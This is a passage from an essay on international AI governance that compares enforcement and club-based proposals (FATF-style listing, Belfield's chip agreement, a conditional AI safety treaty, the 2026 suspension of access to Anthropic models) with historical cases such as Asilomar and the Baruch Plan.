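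Finally, states may turn a promise that nobody can enforce internationally into domestic law. Members of the International Labour Organization at first agreed only to submit its draft conventions to their legislatures or other competent authorities. Once a legislature passes a convention into law, inspectors can check factories and courts can fine their owners. A government could likewise turn an AI pledge into a licensing rule, which would expose companies to penalties even though the government itself had faced none. But a government can usually repeal its own laws, and it might not apply them to its own military projects.

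### Several bodies instead of one

Voluntary cooperation can work through several institutions at once. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies and agreements with no single head, halfway between one comprehensive institution and a collection of unconnected ones. They applied the term to climate policy, and thought such an arrangement could adapt to different problems and new knowledge more easily than a single treaty. If talks stall in one body, states can go on working in another.

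Huw Roberts and co-authors applied the idea to AI in 2024. They argue that competition between states and gridlock in existing international institutions stand in the way of a powerful new AI body. They would rather strengthen the institutions that already work on AI, and improve coordination among them, than wait for a central authority. This is a sensible approach for the near term, but it leaves open whether institutions that can each do little could do more together.

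Overlapping rules can also do harm. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules often work against each other, although scholars usually present them as alternatives or complements. A state that dislikes a strict rule in one body can promote a looser one elsewhere and claim to be following international standards. Participation in AI initiatives is also uneven. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that all seven G7 countries had joined every one of the most prominent AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states had joined none.

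Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, made the case for an international AI agency in 2021, but by May 2025 he saw no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General had supported the idea of such an agency in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, didn't mention one. Members instead requested a proposal for an office that would help coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources. Chesterman adds that bodies like the UN are poorly suited to including private companies, and often strongly opposed to it, although companies build most of the technology. His judgement suggests that a strong agency is unlikely in the near term, but it doesn't show that weaker arrangements are enough.

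### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are probably the best example of rivals disarming without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for the battlefield) and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do something similar. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

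The American cuts included about 2,150 ground-based warheads, of which 1,300 were artillery shells and 850 were for Lance missiles. The Soviet cuts were probably much larger. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000, and later estimates for Russia were around 2,000. The 1991 START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate and was about the size of a telephone book, by Chayes and Chayes's comparison.

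Both governments wanted much of this anyway. According to the American nonprofit NTI, the US military's Joint Staff had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because the shells were expensive and trouble-prone, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed this. In August 1991, a failed coup against Gorbachev convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Moscow wanted to bring thousands of small, portable warheads back from republics that were about to become independent. And because each side kept thousands of long-range weapons, neither would have been in much danger if the other had cheated.

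In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992, neither Washington nor Moscow promised inspections or a detailed exchange of figures, which became a problem once relations worsened. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Outsiders still can't check how many warheads Russia destroyed. But legally binding treaties from that period did not fare very well either. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, thought the INF Treaty was increasingly likely to collapse as each side accused the other of cheating, and it ended the following year.

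Rivals in an AI race would lack most of these conditions. Frontier AI models aren't obsolete, and the companies that build them don't want to be rid of them. An exchange of announcements might work for particular uses of AI that both sides consider more dangerous than useful. It would be much harder to limit general capabilities this way, because the side that stops first may fall behind for good.

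### The Asilomar guidelines

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, other scientists respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on guidelines. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments.

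The Asilomar agreement had no legal force, but sixteen months later, in June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. In 1980 the researcher Martin Cline tried gene therapy on patients abroad without the approval he needed, and he lost NIH funding. Asilomar's voluntary rules therefore worked partly because a national institution began to enforce them. The NIH also relaxed its rules step by step from the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had feared.

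This was easier than it would be for AI because the biologists were a fairly small community who read each other's papers, most of them depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI research has shifted towards industry. Chesterman reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index counted for 2022. In 2021, he says, the US government gave 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. No public funder could discipline the leading AI companies by withholding grants.

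Asilomar didn't restrain states that wanted weapons, either. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The guidelines were meant to prevent accidents, which the participants largely shared an interest in doing, and included no way to stop a government that wanted a dangerous organism.

### Good compliance with easy promises

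Downs and colleagues object that the managerial school has mostly studied treaties that required little, so its remedies may fail when keeping a promise requires sacrifice. Compliance also does not guarantee results. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Part of the managerial reply is that states seldom use penalties. Chayes and Chayes call military and economic sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect. A deep treaty that depends on sanctions may therefore be no more reliable than one without them. Chayes and Chayes also argue that if members constantly break a treaty, the original bargain probably didn't reflect their interests well enough. This is persuasive for a badly drafted treaty, but it doesn't apply to the missile table, where both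 sides prefer the bargain to having none and each still gains by cheating.

The two camps also explain the oil tanker case differently. Downs and colleagues stress the threat of detention, while Chayes and Chayes give more weight to easier checking and to the big oil companies no longer siding with the shipowners. These explanations are compatible, and the second suggests that a well-designed rule can reduce the need for punishment without removing it.

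The most important reply is that shallow agreements can become deeper. The ozone convention of 1985 contained no substantive obligations. Two years later states agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by then. Downs and colleagues question how much of the reduction the treaty caused. Even on the managerial reading, states took five years to go from a promise to cooperate to an agreement on a complete phase-out. The chemicals changed little in that time, whereas AI models would change a great deal.

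## The case for a small group that rewards its members

Supporters of a club agree that strict rules need penalties, but doubt that the world's governments will create a body to impose them. They propose instead that a few capable states deny chips, cheap finance or access to their markets to countries that don't follow the club's rules. Outsiders would then have a reason to comply, provided that they lose more by staying out than they gain by ignoring the rules. Each member can decide for itself to refuse to buy or sell, so no world authority is necessary.

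A club that rewards its members only works if they can withhold the benefits from outsiders. Nobody can keep clean air from a country that pollutes, so proposed "climate clubs" would charge outsiders a tariff instead. AI chips are easy to withhold as long as few companies make them. But a member can win customers by secretly selling to outsiders the other members have turned away, so the club still has to monitor its own members' exports.

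### The Financial Action Task Force

Several AI proposals borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members are 38 countries or territories and two regional organisations. It suspended Russia in 2023. Its forty recommendations are not legally binding. They describe the laws and supervision that a country should have, such as rules requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

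Experts from other governments examine each country's laws and how well it applies them, then publish a report. Countries with serious gaps may go on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to a plan for closing the gaps. The black list is for countries the task force considers a danger to the financial system. In 2025 these were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The task force calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but it doesn't ask anyone to penalise countries on the grey list.

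The penalty for being listed by the Financial Action Task Force comes from banks. A bank that deals with a listed country has to check its customers more carefully and risks a heavy fine at home if it misses something, so it may charge more or stop doing business there. Ho and colleagues group the task force with the international aviation and shipping organisations, which also monitor whether governments adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them.

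In a 2019 article, the political scientist Julia Morse studied the listing process that the task force introduced in 2010. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the task force recommends. Listed countries acted sooner, and the effect was stronger in economies that depended more on international capital. But the task force gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, so listed and unlisted countries also differ in other ways.

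Estimates of the financial cost vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That is a large effect for a list with no official penalty. But Robert Kudrle, in a 2009 study of tax havens, found that blacklisting had no consistent effect on their banking business.

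Countries outside the task force complain that they have no vote. Around 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the recommendations, but only the members decide, by consensus, which countries go on the lists. Pakistan, a non-member, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister told his party that India, a member, had helped to keep Pakistan there. The task force has listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never a G7 country.

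The task force's richest members do not have the best record of applying its rules. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, asking for shell companies without having to prove who they were. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries did, and the task force had put many of those havens under pressure. The pressure seems to have worked on the outsiders, but the members had less reason to apply the rules to themselves.

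An AI club would also have a harder time imposing its penalty. A bank that avoids a listed country protects itself from fines, while a chip company that turns away a foreign customer loses the sale. Governments would have to force their own companies to give up those sales for years.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI development, examine each country's laws and regulators, and certify the countries that met the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries chips and other inputs. Imposing both restrictions could be a condition of certification.

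*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, adds that companies would need a licence to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation. Trager and co-authors suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Firms that rent out computing power could then turn away unlicensed developers. The new organisation could be part of the UN or independent, and might not be intergovernmental. It could, for example, be modelled on the International Organization for Standardization, whose standards influence national regulation although it can't compel anyone.

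Certifying countries has practical advantages. There are far fewer governments than AI projects, and a foreign examiner can judge a licensing law without seeing a company's code. Governments also keep the right to regulate their own companies, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that puts international inspectors in every data centre. But a country can have excellent laws and still overlook a breach by its most important company, and examiners who check every few years might not discover the breach until the model was in use.

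The trade restrictions become more powerful as the club grows, since each new member closes another market to outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues think that if the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong incentive to join. They compare the plan to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the EU market. But excluding an AI system is much easier than excluding every product that AI helped to make, because a customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car.

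Expelling a leading member would also be very hard. If the United States failed its examination, the other members would have to stop trading with the country that supplies most of their frontier models. The Financial Action Task Force has never tried anything like that, and a new organisation probably wouldn't either.

### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that rely more directly on chips. Access to the most advanced chips is a main reason to take part in each.

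| Institution | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make companies report, and perhaps later get approval for, training runs above a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations |
| International AI Agency | Develop common safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries that the agency hasn't found compliant |
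| Allied public-private partnership | Train frontier models in a joint project led by the United States |

The agency would be more intrusive than the organisation Trager and co-authors describe, because it would monitor companies and data centres as well as national laws, and might eventually send inspectors. The chips agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. A country that lost access to chips for failing to comply could regain it by changing its practices.

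Belfield gives two main reasons why this could work. First, the supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, he says, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could start the agreement. Second, stockpiling chips is of limited use because new generations quickly make them obsolete. A country that loses access can keep using the chips it has, but it gradually falls behind.

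Members would track the chips through a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Later, chips could contain features that make smuggling harder. For example, a server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, because signals take longer to travel farther. A chip could also stop working, or slow down, unless it regularly received a signed certificate from another party. That would let the supplier disable stolen chips, but an honest buyer would know that the supplier could disable its chips too.

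Belfield thinks building these institutions could take years or decades. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't get its model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. He also assumes that progress at the frontier will keep requiring more computation, and says the case for his plan would be much weaker if it didn't.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

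Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose duties begin only when a model passes a threshold of training computation. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. This would be more than a routine technical decision, because the thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

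The institutes would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to at least some of the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some other proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

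The condition makes the treaty easier to sign. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can join expecting never to have to stop anything. It would have refused the MIRI draft, which halts progress from the start. But when an institute calls for a pause, that government is likely to dispute the result, and the tests leave plenty of room to do so. The British institute has said that current tests can't certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet they require a pause when an institute determines that it does. Many results would probably establish neither, and it matters a lot whether development continues in the meantime.

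There is also a conflict of interest. The most sensitive tests need security clearances and deep access to the model, so they may have to take place in the country where the company built it. An American institute would then judge American models, the US government would enforce the result, and other members would have to trust both.

The treaty is only partly a club. Scholefield and colleagues say that it needs both the United States and China, and they would attract other countries mainly with trade and a share of AI's benefits. If both powers joined, members could put strong pressure on almost any third country. They could do much less if one of the two violated the treaty, because each already has strong reasons to limit what it sells to the other.

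### The suspension of foreign access in 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a supplier can withhold AI. Ten days after President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their models for voluntary vetting, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic that Miotti's essay mentions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It covered two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic cut off access for all customers, including Americans.

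Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland)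 calls the episode the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and says it raised legal questions about whether export controls can cover access to a model. OpenAI also limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

So a supplier state can cut off the whole world in an evening, far faster than it could by restricting chip exports, since chips keep working after delivery. But the order made no demands of foreign governments, and the concessions came from an American company. The episode therefore shows that a club could impose its penalty, but it provides little evidence about whether other countries would change their laws to avoid it.

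Europe's first reaction was to look for ways to depend less on the United States. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like these. He suggested securing access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backing those contracts with credible trade threats.

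A club could treat its members more predictably, with published conditions for access and a clear way to regain it. Members would still depend on the supplier's promise to keep supplying them, which is a form of voluntary cooperation. If Washington can cut off allies without notice on national security grounds, membership is worth less, and governments have less reason to accept strict rules in exchange for it.

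### A club without China

Belfield thinks his agency would probably have to begin without China because of its rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Starting without China may be realistic, but it would leave one of the two leading AI powers outside the rules and give it even more reason to develop its own chips and models. Some critics of the June suspension similarly argued that even a pause of less than three weeks gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

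Belfield replies that American export controls already aim to deny China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. His plan for the allied project also ends with agreements with adversaries. This is a fair answer to the charge of provocation, since the club might be less hostile than current policy, but it doesn't settle whether members could adopt strict rules while China remained outside. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the club could not slow its own developers by much more than that without losing the lead. Its rules would have to stay fairly undemanding unless the chip controls made the lead much longer.

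### Substitutes for what the club withholds

A country that can't buy chips will try to smuggle them, make them or manage with fewer. Belfield accepts this, but wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively limited and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own chips. He also expected frontier training to become harder to imitate as it grew, citing a projection that the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, with tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power.

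Substitutes seem to be improving. According to an NDTV Profit headline from the summer of 2026, Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, was serving a massive open-source model with "zero foreign chips". Serving a model to users is easier than training one at the frontier, so this doesn't refute Belfield. But a country may not need a frontier model to be dangerous. The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, so chip controls might keep outsiders well behind the leaders without stopping them from reaching a capability that the club was founded to contain.

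One possible reply is that the club should act early, while outsiders still need its chips, to bring them in on terms they will want to keep. Building the club gradually over decades would waste that opportunity. Another reply is to rely more on access to markets, as Trager and co-authors do, because a country can learn to make chips but can't replace American and European customers in the same way. Market access would work best on countries that export a lot, and much less well on a government that wants AI for its army.

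### Club or cartel

A group of rich countries that decides who may buy the most useful technology looks like a cartel to those outside it. Belfield expects it to face the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent such limits.

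Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, made a related criticism after the Anthropic suspension. He wrote that the first partners to regain access were American, although the technology affects people everywhere, and that one national administration now decides by default who may use it. Britain and the United States test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, while the other 191 UN members have no such assurance.

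Defenders of such a club usually argue that open admission makes it different from a cartel, because a safety club gains from every country that adopts its rules, while a cartel profits by keeping others out. This argument is convincing only if the conditions are public, the founders pass the same examination as applicants, and every country that meets the standard gets the chips. The founders would have a commercial reason to withhold chips from qualified applicants, because their companies compete with the applicants'. An independent body could certify applicants, as Trager and co-authors propose, but the chip-exporting governments could still refuse to sell.

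Accascina would give outsiders a role through a small UN unit that tests models. It would start by inviting the companies to extend the agreements they already have with the British and American governments. Outsiders would then have their own source of information about the risks, while the members kept control of the chips. The companies might welcome a certificate that more countries trust. He concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories to such a body.

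## Whether the leading powers would accept an enforceable mandate: the Baruch Plan

The United States and China have never negotiated over any of the AI proposals described above, so nobody knows how they would respond to a serious offer. Atomic energy offers better evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union argued at the UN between 1946 and 1949 over the Baruch Plan and a Soviet alternative.

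In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That November, three months after it destroyed Hiroshima, it joined Britain and Canada in calling for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in December, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals. The Commission's twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada.

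### Why the American experts gave up on inspection alone

Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three business executives. Their study of March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report explains that the consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security by itself.

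Their main reason was that most of the steps in peaceful and military nuclear work are nearly identical. A reactor that produces heat for a power station also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If a treaty prohibits only the bomb, every country may legally mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, and inspectors have to work out what each government intends to do with the material.

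Inspection would also be an enormous job. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant under national control would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, because they could not look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such work, and they expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would. Meanwhile, countries would still suspect each other, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

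### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With a licence, they could also generate power from "denatured" fuel, to which the Authority would add something that made it hard to use in a bomb.

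International ownership makes inspection easier because inspectors only have to find mines or plants that shouldn't exist, without guessing at a government's intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal, whatever its purpose. Barnard and colleagues call such a mine a "red light". Inspectors might miss one site, but a serious bomb programme needs a chain of mines, refineries, reactors and laboratories, which the consultants thought no government could hide. If the Authority suspected a secret site, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country to let inspectors in.

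The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. This was an odd kind of security, because it depended on no country getting far ahead of the others but would have brought several of them closer to a bomb than they were in 1946.

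Part of the design also rested on a technical mistake. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing isn't possible in the way people then believed. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors that ran on denatured fuel under national or private control. Without effective denaturing, the Authority would have had to take over those reactors as well, or send in the large teams of inspectors that the plan was meant to avoid. The consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

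The Authority would have had very strong powers of ownership and verification, but the consultants attached no penalties to its rules. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, they left enforcement out on purpose because they didn't want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. If a country broke the rules, the others would get an early warning and could then act, together or alone.

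### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom both American parties respected, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it and added punishment. The text of his speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

- having or using an atomic bomb illegally
- having or separating material for a bomb illegally
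- seizing the Authority's property, or property it had licensed
- deliberately interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Baruch didn't specify the penalties. He asked only that they be as immediate and certain as possible, and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He wanted to keep the veto on other matters. Penalties had to be fast because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

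The United States would give up its own bombs last. The treaty would fix the exact stages, but the speech and the consultants' report imply roughly this order:

1. During the talks, the United States discloses enough theory for other governments to judge the plan.
2. Governments ratify the treaty. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. The Authority takes over or builds the dangerous plants, and the United States supplies the technical knowledge it needs for each stage.
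4. Once the controls work and the penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States was giving up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. Barnard and colleagues had openly presented it as an advantage, writing that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have plants on its own soil.

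### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse order five days later. States would first sign a convention prohibiting the production and use of atomic weapons, and within three months they would destroy all existing ones. Each would pass its own laws to punish violations. One committee would recommend ways to exchange scientific information, and another would study how to make sure that states complied. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

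| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | International ownership | International ownership or management | No international ownership |
| **Verification** | Mostly through the Authority's own operations | The same, with guaranteed access for its staff | For a committee to study |
| **Punishment** | Left open | Penalties fixed in the treaty | National laws, with sanctions for a committee to study |
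| **Veto over punishment** | Left open | None | Kept |
| **American bombs** | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

Gromyko's proposal would have placed nearly all of the burden on the United States, since no other country had a bomb to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, write that the Soviet government didn't expect Washington to accept it. They write that the Soviets made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme.

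### What the votes were

Wu's study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), follows the talks to their end. In July 1946 Gromyko said his government could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. In October the Commission's technical committee found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, although its Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because the Americans had supplied limited information. At the end of December ten members of the Commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

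The Security Council could not agree on the report and in March 1947 asked the Commission for another. The Commission produced a more detailed one in September, after turning down twelve Soviet amendments. In May 1948 it admitted in its third report that it had reached a stalemate. The following month the United States asked the Security Council to approve all three reports, and the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November but could only recommend it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

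In December 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on the Baruch Plan, in a commission that could only make recommendations. It cast its veto eighteen months later, when the talks had already failed. People who say it vetoed the plan in 1946 are combining these two events. Zaidi and Dafoe say that others understood the abstentions as an effective veto, which is a fair description of the politics. But the voting rules mattered less than the word "veto" suggests, because the plan needed a treaty, and the Soviet Union could have refused to sign one even if no country had a veto at the UN.

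### The veto clause and intrusive inspection

The most common explanation for the failure is Baruch's clause removing the veto over punishment. It was the only part of the American plan that Gromyko answered directly in his first speech, and Time magazine reported that other delegates also privately criticised it as unrealistic. The Soviet Union had good reason to object, because the ten governments that voted for the Commission's report in December would probably have outvoted it on punishment too. The United States would also have lost its veto, but in 1946 it could count on a majority.

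Yet removing the veto would have given the majority little power over Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe think the clause removing it had almost no strategic value, because the only serious sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and any country willing to fight could do so without a vote. If they are right, Baruch made a mistake by insisting on the clause. The United States would have lost almost nothing by dropping it and would have learned whether the Soviet government had other objections.

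The Soviet Union had other objections. Wu reports that Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. The majority tried to meet some of these concerns. It decided that the Authority need not own uranium still in the ground, and that the treaty, rather than the Authority's officials, should set the rules for where plants would go. Inspectors looking for secret sites would in some cases have needed a warrant from a national or international court. None of this changed the Soviet position on the plan as a whole.

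The Soviet government did become more open to inspection, though. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces this change through Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he let Molotov propose permanent control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

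In practice, the Soviet Union would accept only periodic inspections of plants that a country had declared. Its proposals barely addressed secret plants, and it was secretly building its own bomb at the time. American officials dismissed the offer as little more than bookkeeping. That was too harsh, because regular visits to declared plants can reveal something about a country's programme, but the inspections would have been easy to evade in 1946, when there was no reliable list of plants.

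### The order of steps

Many arms agreements have to settle who goes first. Suppose a government values a completed agreement at 5 and counts being left exposed as a loss of 10. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other side will follow is more than two in three. If the two sides split the exchange into ten equal steps, a government that stops at the first sign of cheating risks a loss of only 1. If any cheating would show at the first step, the government then needs to think the chance is only more than one in six.

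Atomic energy was hard to split up like this. The Soviet Union could not take back a survey of its uranium once the Americans had seen it, and the United States would have kept its monopoly even with only a few bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than twenty atomic bombs in the world in 1947. Washington also had reason to keep its bombs until the end. It had sent most of its troops home after the war, and Wu says it tried to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army.

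The disputes over stages and the veto were connected from the beginning. At the Moscow conference of December 1945, the Americans wanted the new Commission to proceed by stages, and the Soviets wanted it to be closely tied to the Security Council, where they had a veto. According to Wu, each side got what it wanted largely by accepting the other's demand. Six months later Baruch kept the stages but asked the Soviet Union to give up the veto, which must have looked to the Soviets like reopening half of the bargain.

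A different timetable might have made the Baruch Plan easier to accept. Under a proposal that the State Department presented in Moscow in 1945, work on one stage could have begun before the previous one was complete. The United States could then have made its concessions earlier, but the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its uranium and plants while the United States had bombs. No order of steps was safe for both governments as long as each expected the other to cheat.

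### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from using its monopoly for political gain, so they needed a respectable alternative to the Baruch Plan.

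This is the strongest of the four explanations, because it accounts for Soviet opposition even to the parts of the plan that the majority softened, but it has weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes Stalin as close to having a bomb when he rejected the plan, but his first test was more than two and a half years after the December vote. A government can also begin a weapons programme and later trade it away. And Gromyko said he was certain because Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin's decision depended partly on what he expected of Truman, the order of steps mattered too, because under Baruch's plan he could not have tested that expectation until the end.

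His expectation may well have been right. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. In April 1946 Truman had refused to help even Britain build production plants, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating after the war. The official reason was that a secret agreement with Britain was inconsistent with the UN Charter and the upcoming public talks. Still, a government that would not share its production methods with its closest ally would probably have found it hard to give them to an international body with Soviet staff.

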